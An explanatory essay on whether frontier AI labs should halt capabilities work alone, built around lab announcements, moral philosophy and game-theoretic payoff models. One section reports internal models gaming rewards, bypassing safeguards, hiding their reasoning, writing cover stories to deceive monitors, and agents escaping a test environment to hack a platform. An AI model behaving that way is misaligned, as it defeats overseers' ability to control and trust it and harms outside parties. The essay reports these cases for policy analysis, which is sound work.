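# Whether AI labs should halt capabilities work or publication on their own

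## What a lab can halt, and what doing so alone means

Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes stop or delay part of their work because they think it is dangerous, usually while their competitors carry on. People inside and outside the industry have argued since at least 2023 about whether a company should halt alone, and whether doing so would achieve anything. The argument is hard to follow unless the terms are defined, because "pause", "halt" and "slow down" can each mean very different acts.

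A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable built so far. Cheng (2026) described frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks, in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. The best-known American frontier labs are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Few companies can afford to join them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimated that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

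AI developers have short leads over one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### How a lab makes a model

Work on a new model starts with research. Staff test ideas about data, model design and training methods, and sometimes publish what they find. The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large amount of data. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake on the training data, an algorithm adjusts the weights. Anyone with a copy of the finished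 weights and enough computer chips can run the model, so labs guard the weights closely.

Post-training follows pretraining. One of its main techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it passes a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains in ability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from pretraining larger models on more data. A lab that delays pretraining can therefore still make an existing model more capable.

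Once a model works, the lab's own staff can start using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, or release, gives access to customers or the public. Most frontier labs sell access and keep the weights, so they can withdraw a model later, but a company that publishes the weights cannot recall them.

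Capabilities work is the research and training meant to make models able to do more. Safety work includes security, monitoring and alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intent. Separate teams can do the two kinds of work. In late 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to projects focused on alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

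But the line between capabilities work and safety work depends on purpose, and a single experiment can serve both purposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and into what can go wrong. If he is right, some of what a lab learns by studying its models for safety will also help it build better ones. A lab that promised to stop all capabilities work would have to decide, project by project, what the promise covered.

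### Five kinds of halt

A halt is a deliberate stop or delay of a named activity. The table lists halts by how much of a lab's own work they interrupt, from least to most.

| Halt | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a paper | Other developers' access to the result | All of the lab's own research, training and sales |
| Holding back a release | Public and customer access to a new model | Use of the model inside the lab, including work on its successor |
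| Waiting before internal use | Use of a new model to build better ones, for a fixed time | Testing of the new model; development work with older models |
| Delaying a training run | The start or continuation of one run | Research, further training of existing models, sales |
| Stopping all capabilities work | All research and training aimed at greater ability | Safety work; use and sale of existing models |

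Two recent decisions by Anthropic belong in the middle of the table. It introduced a 14-day waiting period before it may use a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, and it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay left the current Claude models on sale, so customers lost nothing they already had.

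The table does not list these measures in order of usefulness. Withholding a paper barely slows the lab's own progress, yet it may slow rivals who would have built on the result. Delaying a training run slows the lab but not its rivals.

### A model held back from release

A lab that withholds a dangerous model from release can still use it internally and train new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at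 all. Some insiders thought the control problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training.

The report cites anonymous sources and gives no number beyond "many," so it is better evidence that the debate exists than of how opinion divides. Neither company disputed the concern in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

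The technical worries that Mills reported support this point, because both arise before anyone decides on a release. Under reinforcement learning, more capable models become better at gaming their rewards, and they can bypass safeguards when that raises their score. Researchers also said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a cover story to deceive the people monitoring them. An unreleased model can also do harm outside the lab. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents running on unreleased models broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

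Using a model internally can also speed up development. A lab can have an unreleased model help build its successor by writing code, designing experiments and analysing results. When the successor does the same for the next model, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its best model now helps determine which products exist later, and how soon. They cite Amodei's remark that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also point out that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards than the versions on sale, and may have permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs.

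An outside estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development considerably. In 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A lab that halts only releases can still use its models to speed up development. The halt protects against misuse by outsiders, who have no access to unreleased models, but it does little to reduce the risk that AI develops faster than people's ability to control it.

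Halts also differ in how easily others can check them. Anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but only the lab knows whether it observes a waiting period before internal use, unless it lets outsiders check. Kwon and Casper note that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or how companies use them. The wording of a promise can also mislead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, so a lab that promises not to deploy a model should say whether its own engineers may use it.

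### Alone, on condition or together

A lone, or unilateral, halt is one that an actor makes without any promise that others will do the same. Its value depends largely on whether rivals respond with replacement or reciprocity. In replacement, a rival does the work that the actor stopped doing, so the halt changes little. In reciprocity, rivals show restraint too. In a conditional halt, an actor offers to stop, but only if named others also stop. In a coordinated halt, several actors stop together, by agreement or because a government requires it.

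The best-known call for a coordinated halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and inclusive of "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols subject to outside audit. The proposal was narrower than its reputation suggests, because research on existing systems could continue and the signatories said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. They also did not ask any single lab to stop while the others continued.

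Whether a halt is unilateral depends on who counts as an actor. If every American lab stopped under an American law, the companies would be acting together, but the United States would be acting alone. Amodei's September 2026 plan likewise separates what Anthropic would do by itself from what needs the whole industry and what needs other governments.

Pacing, the word Amodei prefers, means slowing the rate at which models improve without stopping training altogether. It differs from a pause partly in scale, since a company can pace itself through short pauses in particular activities, such as a delayed run or a two-week wait. It also differs in aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers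 can build it safely; if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he said, it would stop. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin (2026) found a "collective fatalism" behind the industry's preference for pacing. People who expect somebody to invent the technology sooner or later see no use in an indefinite pause, but they can hope to slow development enough to get safeguards in place first.

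Much of the disagreement is about how many years safety research needs. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and so had little to teach about those dangers. Today's models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly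 as the competition permitted. Both estimates are guesses about research nobody has done yet, but the difference matters because a lead of some months can cover part of Amodei's year or two and very little of Lifland's many years.

### The debate from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, and the frontier labs kept training models. Many developers instead adopted safety frameworks, which are written policies that set out which safeguards each danger requires. Some also set out when the company will stop, as an early promise by Anthropic did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

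In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing the whole field, because each company was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Later that month, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, without a matching commitment from any rival.

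## The argument that halting alone does no good

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 gave its rivals at least six weeks to catch up or pull ahead. Many people in the industry and the US government expect any lone halt to help rivals in the same way, so that the lab that stops loses its place to a competitor without making anyone safer. Their argument has five steps.

1. If one lab halts, its rivals will go on at the same speed.
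2. The lead then passes to a developer who takes less care.
3. The halting lab loses revenue, staff and influence.
4. So the danger to the world is as great as before, or greater.
5. So the lab should go on, or at least may go on.

Premises 1 to 3 are predictions about companies, investors, engineers and governments. Step 4 combines them into an estimate of danger, and step 5 draws a moral conclusion from that estimate. If a halt leaves the danger unchanged, it may be permissible for the lab to continue, but that alone doesn't oblige it to. Anyone who thinks the lab *should* continue has to show that a halt would increase the danger.

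Step 4 does not follow from the three premises alone. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of the next one and stops. If the runner-up keeps its speed, the world reaches the leader's next level of ability about three months later than it otherwise would have. The argument therefore holds only if this delay is worth no more than what the world loses when the runner-up takes the lead.

### The version about rival companies

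Anthropic, which has since halted alone, gives one of the clearest statements of the argument in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its introduction describes a case in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others train and deploy models without strong protections. Anthropic warns that this could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

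Anthropic took this as a reason not to promise in advance that it would follow its own recommendations for the industry if nobody else did. It did not rule out halting, and it promised to delay if it had a significant lead and could not make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk. Premise 2 fails in that situation because no less careful developer is close enough to take over.

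Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, make a milder version of the argument in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement published on 4 June 2026. They think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but they fear one that lets "the least cautious actors catch up". They write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a verified pause by several labs. It would change which company leads without starting the wider public deliberation they want. Because they allow that a lone pause could do some good, their view is weaker than the one in step 4.

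The pace of progress helps explain why a lab would fear falling behind. The length of the tasks that models can complete with 50 per cent reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If a lab stood still for a year while its rivals kept to the newer trend, their models would end up handling tasks eight times as long as its own. At the older rate, the tasks would be a little over three times as long. Few halts would freeze a lab so completely, but the comparison shows that a halt of a given length leaves a lab further behind when progress is faster.

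The worry extends well beyond Anthropic. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, according to experts, so many employees had turned to the government because no single company can credibly slow down by itself. The experts said a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

Premise 1 has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), development did not slow around the time of the June essay. Google and Meta released new products that week, and on 9 June Anthropic itself released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But no lab had halted, so rivals had no halt to respond to, and the episode shows only that a call for restraint achieves little when the company making it keeps releasing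 models.

Premise 2 depends on a comparison of the labs' safeguards, which every lab has an incentive to make in its own favour. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the essay appeared, and the Fudan analysis cites an industry analyst, Holger Mueller, who asked whether the company wanted to freeze the competitive landscape. A financial motive is a reason to prefer outside comparisons to the labs' own accounts, though it does not make the premise false.

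Some insiders also doubt that any lab is careful enough for it to matter much which one leads. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's post. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but that its staff "do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, the world may lose little when a lab that tries hard to do so gives up the lead to one that tries less.

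Coxon's departure also complicates premise 3. He left because he did not want to contribute to the race, so a lab can lose staff by continuing capabilities work as well as by halting it. The effect of a halt on revenue is harder to judge, because no frontier lab has stopped all capabilities work for long enough to show it. Anthropic has, however, risked revenue on principle in another dispute. In early 2026 it refused to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude, and the US government told federal agencies to suspend their use of its technology. Anthropic said the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In late May it still completed a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to the Fudan account. Investors evidently tolerated the loss of a large customer, but they might be less patient with a company that gave up its place at the frontier.

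### The version about China

The US government makes a version of this argument about countries instead of companies. At an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, on 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes his warning at the event that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins. In June, he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

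Bessent's "we" refers to the United States, so his argument has limited bearing on a single lab. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would still be working. Amodei estimates that they are closer to one another than China is to them, so the lead would most likely pass to another American company. China would gain only if losing one lab slowed American AI overall, or if that lab were so far ahead that its closest competitor was Chinese. The China version of the argument is therefore a stronger objection to a halt by the entire American industry than to a halt by one company, and a lab that cites China as its reason for continuing should explain why its domestic rivals could not hold the lead.

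"Less careful" also means something different when the rival is a Chinese lab. Between two American companies, the question is mainly which one tests and guards its models better. Bessent appears to be concerned about national power. A Chinese lab could match the best American safeguards and still alarm him, because of what the Chinese government might do with a capable model that worked as intended. Evidence about lab safety would not settle that disagreement.

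How long the United States could stop without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. In late May, Bessent described China as "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. If he was right, the United States could halt for less time than the gap and stay ahead, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it cannot pause at all. He might reply that Washington should not give up any of its lead, because the lead is useful for bargaining. Two weeks earlier he had said that America's lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That argument applies premise 3, that whoever falls behind loses influence over the rules, to a country.

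The claim that "the Chinese won't pause" is a prediction about a government, and events since September have only partly tested it. Eight days after Bessent spoke, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue that included exchanges on testing models and communication about serious incidents, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but no commitment to slow development. Beijing is evidently willing to talk about dangers, but whether it would match an American halt remains unknown.

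### If someone else will build it anyway

Even if premises 1 to 3 are true and a halt would leave the danger unchanged, that might not excuse the lab for continuing. Philosophers have long argued about such cases. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. The puzzle is hardest for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

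The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. People often confuse this excuse with the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but Glover separates the two.

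Glover answers the excuse about small contributions with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. By the next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one of the hundred beans on every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the wording that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, so if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it.

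This counts against a developer's excuse that it adds only slightly to the speed of the race, but not against the excuse that someone else will build it. Suppose the story also had a spare bandit waiting outside the village to replace each one who stays at home. A bandit who refuses to go would then save no beans. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the consequentialist verdict that Glover defends, that an act is not wrong if it genuinely makes no difference.

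Glover also distinguishes harms that grow gradually from those with a sharp boundary. Using an electric heater during a power shortage makes the blackout slightly longer for everyone, but a vote in an election has no effect on the result unless it changes the winner. AI could be dangerous in both ways. If more labs mean more misuse and more pressure to hurry, one lab's halt removes some of the harm. If the main danger is one system that escapes human control, a halt helps only if it changes whether, when or how safely someone builds that system.

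But Glover thinks that people who say "someone else will" usually overlook the side effects of what they do. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do more useful research, whereas the rival who takes it probably would not have chosen other work for its usefulness. A lab that halts could likewise move people and computer chips to safety work. The scientist's refusal may also influence colleagues, and it lets him campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that an obscure researcher would have little influence, unlike the famous philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could matter a great deal. A frontier lab is more like Russell, because it is one of only a handful of such companies, and governments pay attention to what it does.

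Glover calls side effects that build on themselves "spirals". When people stop buying a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and still fewer people buy it. Restraint among AI companies could spread in the same way, and so could its abandonment, although he warns that nobody can reliably predict where a spiral will start. Premises 1 and 3 are in tension. The argument depends on the halting lab having influence worth protecting, but also on its rivals ignoring a halt, the signal that would require the greatest sacrifice from the lab. Both could be true if rivals would copy safety practices that require little sacrifice but would not copy a halt, though that claim needs its own evidence.

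Glover accepts the excuse when the side effects are too small to change the result. At the end of his article he adds, half in jest, that people who accept it should sometimes keep quiet about it. This matters for AI because a leading lab that announces that stopping is pointless gives every other lab a reason to carry on.

### Harm that several builders do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepts less of the excuse in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the five mistakes is to look only at the effects of single acts and ignore the effects of what several people do together. In one of his cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him before it takes effect. Neither changes whether the man dies, since the other would have killed him anyway. If that excused each of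 them, nobody would have done wrong. Parfit concludes that both act wrongly, because together they harm the man, who would have lived if both had acted differently.

Parfit's reasoning would also condemn two labs that each build an uncontrollable system and excuse themselves by pointing at the other, even if premise 1 were true of each. But it does not follow that either must halt alone. When he explains why people ought to contribute to a shared benefit, Parfit makes it a condition that each person believes enough others will contribute too. In his example, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Each should pour, even though no man would notice his thousandth of a pint, because enough others are pouring. A lab that expects every rival to keep racing does not meet that condition.

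But according to Parfit, someone who has done the best thing open to him alone may still have failed to do what he ought. He should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and persuaded the group to do so if he could. So if a lab sincerely believes premise 1, working for a joint halt becomes more urgent. By this test, signing a statement such as *Pacing the Frontier* counts in a lab's favour, and lobbying against common rules counts against it. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has accused OpenAI of such lobbying, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

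Another mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring small chances when the stakes are huge. A voter in an American presidential election might have one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. But by his figures the result affects two hundred million people, so the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit per person, minus the burden of voting. Similarly, if a lone halt lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. A small chance of making a difference is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a halt. But if the halt raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, 8,000 more people would die in expectation, so the case for halting depends on whether a careful builder's withdrawal makes the world safer or more dangerous.

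### The careful builder's reply

A lab can answer Glover and Parfit by denying that its work is harmful. If it builds more carefully than whoever would replace it, finds dangers sooner and persuades others to adopt its safeguards (Anthropic calls this a "race to the top"), its presence lowers the danger. Stopping would then expose people to greater risk just so that the lab could avoid taking part. This is the best reply to the charge that "someone else will" is an excuse, because it can establish the stronger form of step 5, that the lab *should* continue.

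One of Parfit's cases supports this argument. X has poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only by an act that also causes the poisoned man's immediate and painless death. Parfit thinks Y ought to act, because the act greatly benefits someone else and does not make things worse for the poisoned man. X alone is the murderer. A careful lab can claim to be in Y's position, with its reckless rivals in X's.

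Glover discusses a similar choice, taken from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and is told that if he shoots one himself, the rest will go free. Williams thought the answer was not obvious, because the traveller's integrity should count for something. Glover replies that people who refuse to do harm themselves often leave others to suffer for it, and here nineteen more people would die. Someone who holds that doing harm is worse than allowing it will side with Williams, and can accept step 4 but reject step 5. Coxon's resignation is somewhat similar, in that he did not want to take part, whoever might replace him.

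Unlike Y or the traveller, a lab that trains a stronger model may push its rivals to hurry, and so add to the danger it cites as its reason for building. Y knows that the poison is already at work, and the traveller's shot will not lead the soldiers to round up more captives. The lab also has to estimate its own advantage in safety, which neither of them has to do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful leader would bring a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careless one 12 per cent. Handing over the lead then adds two percentage points of risk. But if the delay gave researchers and governments time to bring the careless leader's figure down to 9 per cent, halting would lower the risk by one point. The careful builder's reply works in the first case and fails in the second, so it depends on a measured difference in safety as well as good intentions.

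### What evidence would bear on each premise

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims, although before a halt they are forecasts. The evidence differs between the two versions of the argument.

| Premise | Evidence about rival companies | Evidence about China |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals go on at the same speed | Other labs' training plans, spending and release dates before and after a halt | Chinese labs' progress after an American slowdown; Beijing's response to a concrete offer |
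| The lead passes to someone less careful | Who is next in line and how far behind; outside audits that compare safeguards | The size of China's lag; its labs' safety testing; how its government uses AI |
| The halting party loses revenue, staff and influence | Sales, funding, resignations and job applications after a halt; whether rivals and officials still listen | Whether the United States keeps its bargaining power when its lead shrinks |

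Step 4 is also a factual claim, but it is harder to check because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a halt. The best available evidence would be forecasts of how much risk each month of delay removes and how much a change of leader adds. They could defeat the argument on factual grounds alone if they showed that a lone halt lowers the danger. If they showed that the danger stays the same, people would still have to decide whether a company may build something that could kill everyone because a competitor would otherwise build it.

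## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Reporters often describe the labs' position with a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, yet any lab that slows alone risks losing. If that is right, racing is in each lab's own interest, whatever its rivals do. But two labs that can each race or halt might be in a different game, and in one such game a lab should halt even if the other doesn't.

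### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect serves less time by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Two labs are in the same position if each does better by racing, whether its rival races or halts, but both would be better off if they both halted than if they both raced.

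The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if he expects the other to, and chase a hare if he doesn't. In the AI version, each lab prefers to halt if its rival halts and to race if its rival races. Both labs halting and both labs racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both labs would rather both halt, but each needs some confidence that the other will halt before it chooses to.

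In the third game, sometimes called harmony, halting is best for a lab whatever its rival does, so the lab has reason to halt even without a treaty or a promise from anyone.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the same two labs can be in any of the three games. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 100 to a lab, and a rival's safe win is worth 50, since the lab still gets some benefit from the technology. If both labs make the same choice and nothing goes wrong, they share the outcome, which is worth 75 to each. A catastrophe is worth minus D to each. Its probability is 30 per cent if both labs race, 20 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if neither does.

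A lab's expected payoff is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability:

- Both race: 0.70 × 75 − 0.30D = 52.5 − 0.30D
- The lab races and its rival halts: 0.80 × 100 − 0.20D = 80 − 0.20D
- The lab halts and its rival races: 0.80 × 50 − 0.20D = 40 − 0.20D
- Both halt: 0.98 × 75 − 0.02D = 73.5 − 0.02D

If the rival races, the lab gives up 12.5 points (52.5 minus 40) by halting but cuts the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.10D. Halting is therefore better when D exceeds 125. If the rival halts, the lab gives up only 6.5 points by halting too and cuts the probability by 18 percentage points, so halting is better when D exceeds about 36.

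So the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma when D is below 36, a stag hunt when it is between 36 and 125, and a harmony game when it is above 125. The table gives one lab's payoffs for one value of D from each range.

| What the labs do | D = 20 | D = 80 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 46.5 | 28.5 | −7.5 |
| The lab races, its rival halts | 76 | 64 | 40 |
| The lab halts, its rival races | 36 | 24 | 0 |
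| Both halt | 73.1 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

In the stag hunt, halting can be a lab's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will halt. When D is 80, a lab gains 7.9 points by halting if the rival halts and loses 4.5 if the rival races, so halting has the higher expected payoff once the lab puts the chance of a matching halt above about 36 per cent. Offers and signals between labs can therefore matter in this game by changing that estimate, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma they make no difference unless they also change the payoffs.

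*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND research institute, found a similar switch in a model of two countries. Both countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of hurrying. If the perceived risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race. Despite the report's title, whether the countries face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how they weigh the risks.

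### Whether one fewer racer lowers the danger

A threshold of 125 is not very high. It means a lab should halt alone if its leaders think a catastrophe is a little more than one and a quarter times as bad as winning is good, and most people would consider human extinction far worse than that. But the result depends on the assumption that one racer is less dangerous than two.

Suppose the risk with one racer is 25 per cent instead of 20. Halting alone is then better than racing only when D exceeds 300, and at 29 per cent only when D exceeds 1,700. At 30 per cent, the same risk as with two racers, halting alone is never better. Against a racing rival, halting is worth 35 − 0.30D and racing is worth 52.5 − 0.30D. The catastrophe term cancels, so racing is better by 17.5 points however bad the catastrophe would be. If the rival is so careless that the risk rises to 35 per cent when it races alone,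 racing is better by 20 + 0.05D, and a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for racing.

Even so, the labs would not be back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 30 per cent when only one lab races, a lab whose rival has halted gets 70 − 0.30D by racing and 73.5 − 0.02D by halting too, so it should halt at any positive D. The game is a stag hunt throughout, in which a lab does better by halting only if its rival also halts.

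One lab's halt could lower the danger in two ways. First, each lab's system may be a separate chance for something to go wrong. If every racing lab had an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two racers would carry a risk of 36 per cent, and a lab would do better to halt alone once D exceeded 50. Second, the remaining lab may take more care when nobody is close behind it. Neither effect occurs if the first powerful system determines the outcome and the rival would build it just as hastily whether or not the other lab halted.

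In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries competing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the first country builds it, 60 per cent if its competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, the first country has good reason to rush too, since that lowers the chance of extinction and gives it more say in the world that survives. But if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Carlsmith concludes that the game can easily be a stag hunt. He adds that slowing down could even be the only equilibrium if each country's attempt adds risk on top of the other's.

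Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players choosing when to deploy a very powerful AI. Whoever deploys first takes nearly everything, but a failure ruins both. Waiting therefore protects neither player, and the size of the disaster cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

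The reasoning holds if waiting leaves the danger unchanged. Tan defends this by saying that his players are already in a race where the opponent accelerates by default, whereas Abraham and colleagues study a choice made before the race begins. Tan's account is a fair description of the labs in 2026, but it shows only that the rival will keep going. A lab that halts alone can still lower the danger if its rival then has more time and uses some of it on safety.

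### Grace's case against the arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has persistently criticized the arms-race comparison. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. If only one player builds, that player gains nine units, and if both build, each loses one. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

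She then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. In this "suicide race", a player who builds loses eleven units and a player who passes loses at most ten, so one player's building gives the other no reason to build. In her intermediate game, the "safety-or-suicide race", building brings a 50 per cent chance of destruction. A player who builds alone loses one unit on average, and each player loses six on average if both build. A player who passes while the other builds loses ten whether the other player wins or disaster follows. Each should therefore copy the other, as in a stag hunt.

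Grace used a 50 per cent chance of destruction as an illustration. With her payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when that chance is below 45 per cent, a stag hunt from 45 to 90 per cent, and harmony above that. The 90 per cent threshold is so high because an extra builder adds no danger in her game. Passing while the other player builds saves only the one-unit cost of building, so it is worthwhile only when there is almost no chance of surviving to keep the ten units. Her simple game is therefore good evidence that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but weak support for halting alone.

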